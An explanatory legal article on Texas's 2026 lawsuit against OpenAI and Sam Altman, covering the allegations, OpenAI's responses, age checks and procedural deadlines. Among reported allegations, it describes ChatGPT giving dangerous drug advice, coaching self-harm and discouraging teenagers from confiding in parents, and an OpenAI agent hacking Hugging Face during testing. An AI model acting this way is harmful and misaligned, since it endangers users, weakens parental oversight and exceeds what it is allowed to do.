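# OpenAI's response to the Texas attorney general's lawsuit, and the course of the case after filing

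## What Texas filed against OpenAI and Sam Altman

On 23 October 2026 Ken Paxton, the attorney general of Texas, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He alleges that they misled Texans about the safety and reliability of OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, and broke a Texas law on how online services treat children. The state wants financial penalties and court orders, one of which would stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in Texas.

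Other governments had already sued. The Florida Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI and Altman in a *Complaint* (2026) dated 1 June. On 14 October, eight more states, including Iowa, Arizona and Kansas, filed separate suits in state courts, according to Bot Mutiny's news report *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026). The Canadian province of British Columbia is suing OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco.

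### The parties, the court and the lawyers

The State of Texas is suing several companies in the OpenAI group and Altman himself. Its attorney general, an elected official who enforces the state's consumer protection law, represents it in court. Suing the chief executive by name is unusual, as Smalley noted in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (2026). If Texas won against Altman, he would personally have to pay or obey the judgment, regardless of what the company owed.

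Paxton filed the suit in the district court of Collin County, a state trial court in the suburbs north of Dallas. Earlier in 2026 he had sued Snap, the company behind Snapchat, in the same county under the same two statutes (Bloomberg Government, *Snap Hit With Texas AG Suit Over Addictiveness, Teen Safety*). In May he sued Netflix, and then Meta and its messaging service WhatsApp, under the general consumer law (Crowell & Moring, *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations*, 2026).

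Some of those lawyers work in private practice, including Ashley Keller, a regular in Paxton's technology cases, and Tony Buzbee, who defended Paxton in his 2023 impeachment (Klibanoff, 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*). Paxton was also the Republican nominee for the US Senate when he sued. Klibanoff noted that Elon Musk, whose chatbot Grok competes with ChatGPT, was funding that campaign, and that Texas had taken no action against Musk over pornographic deepfakes that people made with Grok. Those facts may help explain why Paxton chose to sue OpenAI, but they have no bearing on whether the allegations are true. Paxton's term as attorney general ends in January 2027, but the case would pass to his successor because the plaintiff is the state.

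### How a Texas civil case begins

A civil case in a Texas state court begins with a petition, which most other courts call a complaint. The plaintiff uses it to name the people and companies it is suing, allege what they did and which laws they broke, and list what it wants from the court. Each separate legal claim is called a count. These claims are allegations, which the plaintiff has to support with evidence later.

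An answer is the defendant's formal written reply to a lawsuit. Texas allows a very short one, called a general denial, in which the defendant denies everything and so requires the plaintiff to prove its case. A general denial reveals little about the defendant's later arguments.

A motion is a request for a particular ruling from the judge, such as a defendant's request to dismiss a claim or a plaintiff's request to make the other side hand over documents. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. A temporary injunction lasts until the trial is decided, and a permanent injunction comes with the final judgment. Texas has asked for both kinds in its petition, but neither takes effect unless a judge grants it.

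### The first count: deceptive trade practices

Texas brings its first count under the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act (DTPA), the state's general consumer protection law, which makes false, misleading or deceptive business practices unlawful. The conduct alleged, as Bot Mutiny sets it out, is that the defendants:

- failed to warn people of ChatGPT's dangers;
- offered content unsuitable for children without adequate age checks;
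- promoted a product that works unreliably while representing it as reliable;
- offered a product that promotes self-harm while representing it as safe;
- let the product present itself as having human emotions, in order to win users' trust and keep them engaged.

In three of these accusations, Texas contrasts a claim about the product with how the product behaves. It has good reason to do so, because a chatbot's mistakes are not in themselves a deceptive practice. Under this statute, the state must show a difference between what OpenAI led people to believe and what they got. The accusation about emotions is somewhat different because the misleading statements come from the chatbot's own output rather than an advertisement.

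Texas also presents OpenAI's growth as a motive. Its lawyers write that the company's value rose from about $17 billion to more than $1.4 trillion in four years, and attribute the rise to "a web of deceit and the exploitation of users". They open the petition with a remark they attribute to Altman in 2015, that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but would produce great companies in the meantime. The remark is weak evidence, because Altman made it years before ChatGPT existed and because it warned the public about AI rather than hiding its dangers.

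Paxton's office made broader claims in its press release. It alleged that ChatGPT had helped mass shooters and encouraged vulnerable people into suicide. It also described professionals who had been publicly humiliated, users who had lost the ability to think critically, and children addicted to a tool that "fakes human compassion" to collect their data.

### The second count: children online

The second count rests on the Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment Act (SCOPE Act), a Texas law that puts duties on certain online services that minors use. The Texas Attorney General's Office summarised those duties when it opened investigations into Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, and fourteen other firms. A provider may not share, disclose or sell a minor's identifying information without a parent's permission, and it must give parents tools to manage the privacy settings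 on a child's account. The office also interpreted these protections as covering minors' use of AI products, which OpenAI can contest.

Against OpenAI, Texas makes four main allegations under this Act:

- The free version of ChatGPT has "no gatekeeping or age verification mechanism whatsoever".
- The paid version asks for a user's age but has no means of checking the reply.
- The defendants neither ask for nor verify anything about the identity of a person who claims to be a minor's parent, or about that person's relationship to the child.
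- They do not give verified parents the tools that the statute requires, such as a way to limit the sharing or sale of the child's personal information.

OpenAI publishes a page on parental controls for ChatGPT, which Florida cites in the first footnote of its own complaint. The argument in Texas is therefore likely to be more about whether the company's controls and checks meet the statute than about whether it has any.

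Texas cites a report by Common Sense Media, a group that rates media and technology for families, as evidence that the risk to children is real. The report found that one in three teenagers use AI chatbots for social interaction and relationships. This finding, which covers chatbots in general, supports the claim that many minors are exposed to such products, but it does not show how many Texan children use ChatGPT this way or what happened to them.

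Texas law treats a violation of the SCOPE Act as a deceptive trade practice that the attorney general can pursue, so the two counts lead to similar remedies. Texas sought up to $10,000 per violation in an earlier SCOPE Act suit against TikTok, according to Crowell & Moring.

### The incidents in the petition

Texas cites incidents that are already the subject of other lawsuits. It alleges that Sam Nelson, whom it describes as a Texas teenager, died in 2025 after ChatGPT told him he could safely combine kratom, a plant-based drug, with the sedative Xanax. It also alleges that Phoenix Ikner, a student at Florida State University, asked ChatGPT questions before a 2025 shooting there that killed two people and injured six, and that Jesse Van Rootselaar killed nine people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, after extensive conversations with the chatbot.

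These are allegations, and no court had ruled on any of them when Texas sued. Some are also second-hand. Texas takes the Nelson account from a lawsuit by his parents and the Florida account from a complaint by a victim's widow. If OpenAI disputes these events, Texas will need its own evidence, such as records of the conversations.

Two of the three incidents happened outside Texas, but they may still help show what OpenAI knew about ChatGPT's dangers when it described the product to Texans. Texas is not suing on behalf of the victims, however, and a verdict in Collin County would not settle whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths.

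### What Texas wants from the court

Texas asks for both temporary and permanent injunctions. Among their terms, OpenAI would have to:

- stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Texas;
- release no new AI model to Texas users until an independent evaluator, whom the court would approve, had reviewed the model's safeguards and agreed to the release;
- stop ChatGPT from giving users tips on suicide, eating disorders and how to commit violence.

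The second of these would apply to adults as well as children and give a person outside the company the power to block its products in the state.

Texas is seeking civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each DTPA violation, disgorgement and attorneys' fees. A civil penalty is money a defendant pays the state for each violation of a law, whether or not the state proves that anyone lost anything. Disgorgement means giving up gains made by breaking the law. The state has also requested a jury, which would decide disputed facts, while the judge would decide whether to grant an injunction.

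Texas says it seeks more than $1,000,000. Texas procedure requires plaintiffs to place their claim in one of a few brackets, and this is the highest, so the figure is not an estimate of what the case is worth.

The actual sum would depend on how the court counts violations. Suppose OpenAI put one misleading sentence about safety on a web page and 50,000 Texans read it. Texas could recover at most $10,000 if the sentence counts as a single violation, but up to $500 million (50,000 × $10,000) if each reader counts as a separate one. The statute sets only the maximum, so a jury could award far less per violation.

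Texas has obtained very large sums from technology companies before. Smalley recalled that Meta agreed in July 2024 to pay $1.4 billion to settle claims that it had used facial recognition without users' consent. Because that was a settlement, it shows what a company would pay to end a case but is weak evidence of how a Texas jury would count violations. A sum of $500 million is less than 0.05% of the value of a company worth $1.4 trillion. The injunctions could well matter more to OpenAI than the penalties, though the balance might be different for Altman personally.

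### How the attorney general's suit differs from a consumer's

Consumers can also sue under the DTPA, but they have more to prove. A consumer who complains of a deceptive statement must show that they relied on it and that it caused financial loss or mental anguish. A consumer who wins can recover compensation, which can reach three times the financial loss if the defendant acted knowingly. Consumers must also usually give the business 60 days' written notice before suing.

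The attorney general sues under a different provision, section 17.47 of the Texas Business and Commerce Code. To sue, his consumer protection division must have reason to believe that someone has engaged, is engaging or is about to engage in an unlawful practice, and that a suit would be in the public interest. The division sues in the name of the state and can ask for injunctions and civil penalties.

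Bracewell and Syed (2026) explain in *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* that Texas claims this power lets it pursue a deceptive practice even if no consumer relied on it or was harmed by it. They warn that this interpretation would allow the state to bring a case over an old, obscure or subjective statement that never reached a consumer. A court need not accept the attorney general's interpretation in full.

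A family suing over a death has to connect particular ChatGPT conversations to what the user then did, which is hard to prove. If Texas's reading of the law holds, the state can win penalties by showing that OpenAI's statements about safety were misleading, without proving that ChatGPT caused any death.

Section 17.47 has also long required the division to contact a business at least seven days before suing and describe the alleged wrongdoing in general terms. The division can skip this step if it has good cause to believe the business would evade service of court papers or destroy records, or in an emergency that threatens immediate and irreparable harm. The division can still sue a business that stops the conduct after being contacted.

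### Contacts between the states and OpenAI before the suit

OpenAI had been hearing from state attorneys general for months by then. In June 2026 it received a multistate subpoena, a joint legal demand from several states for documents or testimony. On 3 August a coalition of attorneys general, including Texas's, sent the company a letter about a security incident in which OpenAI's tests had led to the hacking of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The coalition demanded that OpenAI stop all such tests until it could show it could run them in a controlled and responsible way, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). On 21 August Alabama opened an investigation and issued its own subpoena, both under the state's deceptive trade practices law.

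The August letter concerned how OpenAI tests its models, while the October petition is mainly about what the company told consumers and how it treated minors. The letter is good evidence that Texas was already in dispute with OpenAI, but a demand about hacking would not by itself have told the company that Texas objected to its age checks or advertising. Section 17.47 would call for a separate contact about those objections, unless an exception applied.

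## What OpenAI has said in public

An OpenAI spokesperson responded to the Texas suit within two days, in a few sentences that did not address the individual allegations. The company had said much more in mid-October, in reply to eight other states that had sued it. That statement described several of the protections for teenagers that Texas calls inadequate.

### The reply to Texas

OpenAI did not immediately respond when Klibanoff asked for comment on 23 October, the day Texas filed the lawsuit. It had issued a statement by 25 October, according to *Техас подал в суд на OpenAI за недостаточную защиту от рисков ИИ* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, and Smalley published the wording a day later. A spokesperson said that OpenAI works with experts to improve ChatGPT, reduce its risks and add safeguards, and that governments have an important role in setting safety standards. The spokesperson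 also said the company was "committed to working with Texas and other states" on policies that would cover the entire AI industry, "not just one company".

In those remarks OpenAI neither admitted nor denied anything that Texas alleges. The spokesperson did not mention children, age checks, Altman or any of the deaths in the petition. Companies often say little just after being sued, and OpenAI had a particular reason for caution because Texas's main claim is that it misled people about safety. The state could use any new public assurance about safety as evidence. OpenAI offered to work with Texas on policy in general, but did not offer to settle the case or to change how ChatGPT works in the state.

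### The eight suits of 14 October

The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts under consumer protection law. A Reuters reporter called the suits the most significant coordinated state action yet against an AI company (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*). Unlike Texas, the eight states also accuse OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, which means unreasonably harming something the public shares, in this case residents' health.

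The eight states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion, and that this won users' trust. They say the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some users to harm themselves or others. Arizona adds that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to give it personal information and sometimes discourages them from sharing that information with parents, friends or the authorities. Arkansas and Montana also accuse the company of collecting children's data unlawfully.

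Some of the complaints go well beyond the chatbot and cite OpenAI's AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. One of these agents hacked Hugging Face. Idaho's lawyers write of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". Besides penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT, the states want to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can give certain assurances about them. Texas's request is narrower because its proposed independent evaluator would control which models OpenAI releases to Texans, not which ones it builds.

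Six of the eight states that sued in October, all but Arizona and West Virginia, had already complained to Altman directly. They signed the August letter about the Hugging Face incident, along with Texas, Florida and seven other states. In it, the 15 state attorneys general (2026) wrote of OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness to ensure the safety of its products". Companies normally answer letters and subpoenas of this kind privately, but OpenAI replied publicly to the October lawsuits.

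### Age limits and age checks

OpenAI told reporters that it intends ChatGPT for people aged 13 and over, and that users under 18 need permission from a parent or guardian (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). These are conditions of use, and a child can get around them by giving a false age. Florida's suit of 1 June seeks to stop OpenAI from collecting certain data from children under 13 without parental consent (Bloomberg Law, *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*, 2026), which implies that some of those children get past the age limit.

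To find minors who have not given their real age, OpenAI began introducing age prediction in January 2026. The software estimates whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18, using the age the user gave, how long the account has existed, the times of day it is used and similar signals. If the software estimates that a user is under 18, ChatGPT automatically applies its teenage safeguards. Adults the software misjudges can lift the safeguards by proving their age with a selfie or an identity document.

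This complicates the allegation that the free version of ChatGPT has no gatekeeping or age verification. If age prediction was running on free accounts in Texas, OpenAI could reasonably call it gatekeeping, because suspected minors get a more restricted product. It is harder to call it verification, because the software only estimates age, and OpenAI asks for proof of age only from people who want fewer restrictions. A 14-year-old whose habits look like an adult's would get the adult version without having to prove their age.

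A system that analyzes an account's history also has little information about people who use ChatGPT without signing up, which OpenAI began allowing in April 2024. Texas may have meant these users when it wrote about the free version.

### Content safeguards and parental controls

In its October reply, OpenAI said that teenagers get a version of ChatGPT with safeguards "designed to reduce" their exposure to sexual or graphic material, violence, and content about eating disorders or self-harm. That statement would be true even if a teenager received dangerous advice, because safeguards can reduce exposure without blocking every harmful answer. It also covers only users whom OpenAI has identified as teenagers, while the order Texas wants against harmful tips would cover users of all ages.

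OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. A parent and a teenager can link their accounts if one accepts an invitation from the other. The parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off voice conversations, image generation and the chatbot's memory of past chats, and prevent the teenager's conversations from being used to train future models. Parents cannot ordinarily read the conversations, although OpenAI said it might alert them if it detected signs of acute distress in the teenager. The teenager can unlink the accounts, but OpenAI then notifies the parent.

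Texas argues that these controls fall short of the law, especially in how OpenAI verifies guardians and how far parents can supervise a teenager's use and privacy settings, according to Radar Digital's *Texas sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT risks* (2026). The state's point about verification looks strong, because an accepted invitation shows only that two account holders agreed to link their accounts. A teenager could link to an older friend or to a second account of their own. Unless OpenAI runs some other check, the system does not establish the adult's identity or relationship to the child, which is what Texas says the SCOPE Act requires.

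The answer is less clear for privacy settings. Keeping conversations out of model training gives parents some control over a child's data, but Texas is asking for tools that limit the sharing or sale of personal information, which is a different use. If OpenAI does not sell or share such information, it may argue that a separate tool would have nothing to limit. Texas could reply that the Act requires the tool regardless.

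The controls also depend on families setting them up. A parent who does not know that their child uses ChatGPT will not send an invitation, and a child who receives one can decline it. OpenAI relies on age prediction to cover those children, and how well that works depends on how accurate the predictions are.

### Break reminders and the usage figures

Since August 2025, ChatGPT has also reminded users to take a break during long sessions, but they can dismiss the reminder and continue. Texas wants the court to restrict features that could encourage compulsive use, and the reminders leave those features in place.

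In its October reply, OpenAI gave two figures to suggest that most teenage use of ChatGPT is ordinary. It said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, building skills or getting work done, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it.

Neither figure reveals much about the young people the states are worried about. If 95 out of 100 teenagers use ChatGPT for 10 minutes a day and the other five use it for 100 minutes, the average is 14.5 minutes, which fits OpenAI's figure. A teenager who uses ChatGPT for homework may also turn to it for companionship, so OpenAI's first figure is compatible with the survey finding in the Texas petition that one in three teenagers use chatbots for social interaction and relationships.

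Both figures also depend on OpenAI knowing which users are teenagers. The data would omit teenagers who gave a false age that the software did not detect, and they might well use ChatGPT differently from the rest.

### Imperfect systems and the Common Sense Media rating

OpenAI told the eight states that ChatGPT has age-specific protections that many other AI products lack, while acknowledging that no system is perfect. The comparison may be accurate, but it would not help much in Texas, where the question is whether OpenAI complied with state law and told the truth about its product.

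The acknowledgment could help OpenAI a little. Texas says the company presented ChatGPT as safe and reliable, and that charge is harder to make against a company that openly admits its safeguards can fail. But OpenAI made this admission to journalists in October 2026, after the conduct that Texas complains of. It would help more if users had seen similar warnings when they signed up.

OpenAI's general remark that nothing is perfect is a weaker answer to Florida's lawsuit, because it does not address the accusation that the company hid particular dangers. Florida accuses OpenAI of knowingly releasing ChatGPT and marketing it aggressively while concealing serious risks (Associated Press, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, 2026). In its 83-page filing, the state also argues that the company should have known the damage its chatbot would cause (Waagmeester, *ChatGPT creators knew product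 would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit*, 2026). Florida has added claims of negligence and product liability, under which a company can be liable for a dangerous product even if it never called the product safe.

Common Sense Media has judged ChatGPT's protections more harshly than OpenAI has. Bot Mutiny reported on 8 October that the group had rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for teenagers. The rating is separate from the survey that Texas cites, and it bears more directly on the case because it concerns ChatGPT itself. It came after OpenAI had introduced parental controls and age prediction, so the group evidently did not think those measures were enough. In January 2026 the group and OpenAI jointly backed a proposed California ballot measure on AI and children's safety, so Common Sense Media is not simply an opponent of the company. Still, the rating is one organisation's opinion,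 and a court would want to know how the group tested the product.

### Rules for the whole industry

OpenAI's preference for rules that cover every AI company was the only point it made in almost identical words to Texas and to the eight states. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri told reporters in October that the company wanted to work with states on "pragmatic AI policies" for the entire industry.

OpenAI had been making related arguments for some time. In a public policy agenda dated 3 June, two days after Florida sued, OpenAI (2026) listed youth safety among its priorities, alongside the safety, security and accountability of its most advanced models. The agenda is a general programme, not a reply to Florida. *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots*, another OpenAI policy paper, calls for harmonised rules to protect young people in the European Union and the United Kingdom "without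 limiting access to beneficial tools". That position is hard to reconcile with Texas's aim of taking ChatGPT away from minors altogether.

The company has a commercial interest here. If a Texas court ordered OpenAI to keep minors off ChatGPT and to wait for an evaluator's approval before releasing each new model, its competitors could go on serving Texan teenagers and releasing models as before. Meta faced a similar problem after it agreed in August 2026 to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety on Facebook and Instagram. The settlement's safety measures did not bind Meta's competitors, and Meta quickly urged them to adopt similar ones.

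Legislators could reasonably be asked to set common rules for all chatbot companies, since a teenager who loses access to one chatbot can open another. A court hearing a consumer protection case has to decide whether the defendant broke existing law, and the defendant cannot excuse itself by showing that other companies did the same. Texas has also been looking at other firms, including Character.AI, under the SCOPE Act.

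### Elon Musk and Paxton's stated reasons

Elon Musk's funding of Paxton's Senate campaign has drawn attention to Texas's choice of targets. Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018 and sued the company and Altman in 2024. Paxton filed the lawsuit 11 days before the 3 November election, and Smalley described the race as close.

OpenAI did not mention Musk or call the suit political in its statement on Texas. The statement's phrase "not just one company" also appeared in Pusateri's response to the eight earlier suits, so it looks like the company's standard response to state lawsuits rather than a complaint about being singled out for political reasons, such as Paxton's donors.

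Paxton also said he would fight to protect Texans from the harms of AI and to keep powerful technology companies from being above the law, Kommersant reported. He argued that because AI is advancing so quickly, OpenAI has a responsibility to protect its users and warn them of the risks, according to Radar Digital. His office blamed the alleged harms on the company's "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race" and to make large fortunes.

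His record gives these reasons some support. In the year before the suit, he also sued or settled with Roblox, a games platform popular with children that has no chatbot to rival Grok. Eight other attorneys general had brought similar claims against OpenAI nine days before he did, and a Senate race in Texas cannot explain their decision. On the other hand, people used Grok to make deepfakes, some of them from photographs of children. California's attorney general opened an investigation, but Texas did not act, despite Paxton's stated concern about AI and children.

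## What happened in the Collin County court through early December 2026

News coverage up to 6 December does not show whether OpenAI has filed the court documents it needs to defend itself against Texas. A statement to reporters does not count as a response in court. The filing deadlines depend on when each defendant formally received the petition. Texans have elected a new attorney general, who will take over the case in January 2027.

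### The public record

Paxton's office posted the petition on its website, and Klibanoff, Smalley and Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* all reported that the state filed it on Friday 23 October. News coverage of the court case appears to end on 26 October.

Those reports do not give the cause number (the Texas term for a court's case number) or name the judge. Collin County has several district courts, so the county alone does not identify the judge. The reports also do not mention the date Texas served any defendant, the names of OpenAI's lawyers, or any answer, motion, hearing, amended petition, ruling or transfer to federal court.

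Reporters often ignore routine filings, so some of these steps may have happened without being covered. The Collin County district clerk's records would answer most of these questions. If OpenAI has moved the case to federal court, the later filings would be in the Eastern District of Texas, which covers the county.

### When the deadlines fall

Texas must serve each defendant by formally delivering the petition with a citation, a notice of the deadline to respond. Under Rule 99 of the Texas Rules of Civil Procedure, the defendant's answer is due by 10 a.m. on the first Monday more than 20 days after service.

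A defendant with legal grounds can try to move a case from state court to federal court, a step called removal. Under 28 U.S.C. 1446, it generally has 30 days from service to file a notice of removal. The state court must then stop work on the case unless a federal judge sends it back.

OpenAI's statement to reporters shows that it knew about the lawsuit by 25 October, but neither deadline runs from the date a defendant learns of a suit. In *Murphy Brothers v. Michetti Pipe Stringing* (1999), the plaintiff had faxed the defendant a copy of its complaint two weeks before formally serving it. The US Supreme Court held that the 30 days for removal ran from formal service, not from the fax.

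As a hypothetical example, suppose Texas served OpenAI on Wednesday 4 November. The main dates would be:

| Step | Deadline in the example | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in state court | 30 November 2026, 10 a.m. | The 20th day is Tuesday 24 November, and the answer is due the following Monday |
| Removal to federal court | 4 December 2026 | 30 days after service |
| Rule 91a motion, a request for early dismissal | 4 January 2027 | The 60th day is Sunday 3 January, so the deadline moves to Monday |

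In this example, the deadlines for answering the suit and for removing it to federal court would both have passed by 6 December. By then OpenAI would have either answered in Collin County or moved the case to federal court, unless it had ignored the suit, which is very unlikely for a company of its size.

Texas may have served the papers later than that. State procedure sets no fixed deadline for service, although courts expect a plaintiff to be diligent. If OpenAI received the petition on or after 5 November, it could still remove the case on 6 December, because a deadline that falls on a weekend moves to the next working day. If it received the petition on or after 10 November, its answer was due no earlier than 7 December.

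The lawyers may also have agreed on dates. Defendants often accept or waive formal service in exchange for a convenient timetable, and if OpenAI did so in late November, it would still have time to answer or to remove the case to federal court. If the agreement only gave OpenAI longer to answer, the 30-day deadline for removal would still apply, because Congress set it by statute and federal courts generally do not let the parties extend it. If OpenAI removed the case late, Texas could have it sent back by objecting within 30 days of the removal.

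Each defendant also has its own dates, and Texas may not have served the OpenAI companies and Altman, who lives in California, on the same day. Under the federal statute, the last defendant served gets a full 30 days to remove the case, and the others can join even if their own time has run out. If Texas served the companies in early November but Altman only at the end of the month, removal could remain possible until late December.

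### What an answer would change

OpenAI's first filing in Collin County may be a general denial. It would prevent Texas from obtaining a default judgment, which a court can enter against a defendant that fails to respond.

A defendant who files a general denial must still state some defences specifically, such as that the plaintiff sued too late, and must swear to certain denials. OpenAI could add these later, because Texas lets parties amend their pleadings fairly freely until shortly before trial. But Altman must object to the court's power over him no later than his first response or lose the objection.

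The first answer also starts the exchange of evidence. Both sides must normally make initial disclosures within 30 days after it is filed, including the names of people who know relevant facts and the documents each side may use. OpenAI would learn more about how Texas plans to prove its claims, and Texas would learn which employees OpenAI considers important.

OpenAI can use Rule 91a to seek early dismissal of a claim it thinks has no basis in law or fact. It must file the motion within 60 days of being served with the petition that first makes the claim. Any hearing must be at least 21 days after the motion is filed, and the judge must rule within 45 days of the filing. If OpenAI filed on 4 January, the last possible day in the example, the ruling would be due by 18 February 2027.

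A Rule 91a motion carries less financial risk for OpenAI than usual. A judge can ordinarily order the losing side to pay the winner's legal fees for the motion, but the rule makes an exception for cases brought by a government. OpenAI would therefore not have to pay the state's fees under the rule if it lost, though it also could not recover its own if it won. If the case were removed to federal court, the federal procedure for dismissal would replace the Rule 91a timetable.

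### The suits against Snap and Netflix

Paxton's earlier suits against technology companies might indicate how quickly this one will move. The Snap case is the closest match because he filed it in Collin County, in February 2026, and relied on the same two statutes. He sued Netflix in May. AI Law Wiki's *News May 12 2026* (2026) lists the state's petition in a Texas district court and an 11 May Courthouse News report about Netflix's data collection and autoplay feature.

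By 6 December, the Snap case was about ten months old and the Netflix case almost seven, while the OpenAI case had been open for 44 days. Comparing how fast the courts worked would require the dates on which Snap and Netflix answered, whether they tried to move to federal court, and how long a judge took to rule on any early motion. Reports written when Paxton sued predate these events. Klibanoff wrote in October that Paxton had "sued or settled with" Snapchat and three other companies over the past year, which does not show how far the Snap case had got.

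Even those dates would be only a rough guide to the OpenAI case. Netflix faces claims under the general consumer law, so its case may not raise the questions about parents' rights and age checks that the SCOPE Act raises for OpenAI. Texas is also asking for unusually broad orders against OpenAI, including one that would require an evaluator to approve new models. A dispute over those orders could lead to hearings much earlier than a dispute over penalties would.

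Texas's facial recognition case against Meta suggests that six weeks without a reported ruling is not unusual. The state sued in February 2022 and settled in July 2024, almost two and a half years later, though that case was in another county and involved different claims.

### A new attorney general

Paxton lost the US Senate election on 3 November to the Democrat James Talarico (Rahman, *How Texas is already breaking from Ken Paxton's conservative agenda*, 2026). Nathan Johnson, a Democratic state senator from Dallas and a corporate litigator, will succeed Paxton as attorney general. Johnson beat the Republican Mayes Middleton by more than five percentage points and will be the first Democrat in the post in almost 30 years.

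Johnson will decide what Texas does with the OpenAI case. The political scientist Brandon Rottinghaus told Rahman that an attorney general has "enormous discretion over which cases to pursue". Johnson could continue with Paxton's petition, file a narrower one, settle or withdraw. A plaintiff in a Texas court can drop its case at any time before it has finished presenting its main evidence, and can usually sue again later.

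Johnson's stated priorities suggest that he might keep the suit. Days after the election, Asch reported in *Texas’ new attorney general wants to focus on consumer protection* (2026) that Johnson wanted the office to concentrate on consumer protection instead of culture wars. In a Texas Tribune interview on 1 December, which appears in The Gilmer Mirror's *Attorney General-elect Nathan Johnson says he’ll scrutinize Paxton’s tenure* (2026), he named consumer protection, antitrust enforcement and market competition among his most urgent tasks and said that Paxton had neglected them. A suit accusing a very large company of misleading consumers and failing to protect children fits those priorities well.

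Party politics is not an obvious obstacle either. Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, is a Democrat and was among the eight who sued OpenAI on 14 October.

On the other hand, Johnson intends to review cases that he considers politicised, according to Klibanoff's *Democrat Nathan Johnson inherits GOP legal machine as Texas AG* (2026). He might review the OpenAI suit because Paxton filed it just before the election and Musk funded Paxton's campaign. Johnson could conclude that Paxton had poor motives for suing and still find the claims sound, since the evidence about ChatGPT is the same whoever brings the case.

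Paxton's office dropped almost two dozen lawsuits between the election and 1 December, including cases against the Council on American-Islamic Relations, a Muslim civil rights group; Jolt, a Latino voting rights group; and Annunciation House, a Catholic charity that helps migrants. Johnson called the dropped cases "bogus" and said Paxton's staff were ending them to keep him from doing it himself. The Tribune described them as suits against nonprofits and individuals, which does not fit the OpenAI case, but the description is too general to prove that the case is still open.

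Johnson's view of unconstitutional laws could also affect the SCOPE Act claim. He told the Tribune that he would not stop enforcing laws merely because he disliked them, but that enforcing unconstitutional laws that take away established rights would conflict with his duties. If OpenAI argues that parts of the SCOPE Act violate the right to free speech, he will have to decide whether he agrees. He could drop the claims based on those parts and keep the deceptive practices claim, which has a separate legal basis.

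Johnson seems at least as likely to narrow the suit as to withdraw it completely. He might, for example, seek stronger age checks instead of a ban on minors using ChatGPT, or drop Altman as a defendant and pursue only the companies. OpenAI may therefore see some advantage in waiting. Settling with Paxton in December would give it certainty, but it might concede more than Johnson would have demanded. But Johnson could also be the tougher opponent, given the importance he places on consumer protection.

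### The private lawyers

Johnson will also have to decide whether to keep Ashley Keller and Tony Buzbee, the private lawyers on the state's team. They can draft court papers, question witnesses and argue before the judge, but their client is the state, so the attorney general decides whether to settle and on what terms.

Buzbee's position looks less secure than Keller's. Buzbee defended Paxton at his impeachment trial, where Johnson was one of the state senators judging the case. Johnson has since promised to "root out corruption" and has not ruled out investigating how Paxton ran the office. Buzbee could still represent the state competently, but Johnson may want a lawyer without ties to his predecessor. Keller's experience from Paxton's other technology cases would be harder to replace.

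News reports on the OpenAI case do not say how Texas is paying either of them. Texas law allows the state to hire lawyers for a contingency fee, which they receive only if they recover money, and limits such fees. The state could also pay by the hour. A contingency fee costs taxpayers little if the case fails, and it lets the office take on companies that can afford large legal teams.

The type of fee could matter a good deal in this case, because much of what Texas wants is not money. Suppose OpenAI offered the state a choice between $100 million with no change to ChatGPT and strict new age checks with no payment. Lawyers working for a share of the money would earn nothing from the age checks, which would give them a reason to prefer the cash that lawyers paid by the hour would not have. Johnson would decide, but he would probably rely on the lawyers' advice about what the case was worth.

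If Johnson replaced them, the state might still owe them for work already done, depending on their contracts. Their successors would need time to learn the case and might ask OpenAI or the judge to postpone some early deadlines.

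## Which court can hear the case, and whether it has power over Altman

OpenAI can try to move the Texas case to federal court, but a federal judge rejected its attempt to move Florida's lawsuit, and its grounds look weaker in Texas. It can also ask to move the case to a different Texas county. Altman has a more promising objection because he lives in California, and Texas courts may have no power over him.

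### How removal works

Federal courts can hear only certain kinds of case. Most of their civil cases either arise under federal law or involve citizens of different states. A defendant can generally move a case from state court to federal court only if the plaintiff could have filed it there.

OpenAI would start by filing a notice of removal in the federal district court that covers Collin County, explaining why that court has jurisdiction (the legal power to hear the case). OpenAI would not need a judge's permission, but for removal on the usual grounds, every defendant whom Texas has served must agree, so Altman might have a say. The state case would halt once OpenAI had notified Texas and filed a copy of the notice with the clerk in Collin County.

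Texas could respond with a motion to remand, which asks the federal judge to send the case back to state court. The 30-day limit on objecting to a late notice also covers other procedural mistakes, but Texas could challenge the federal court's jurisdiction at any time before final judgment. OpenAI would have to show that the court has jurisdiction, and federal courts in Texas resolve doubts in favour of remand.

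The judge has no fixed deadline for ruling on the motion. After a remand, the state case resumes where it stopped. The judge can also order the defendant to pay what the removal cost the plaintiff, including legal fees. In *Martin v. Franklin Capital* (2005), the US Supreme Court held that judges should usually do this only if the defendant had no objectively reasonable basis for removing the case.

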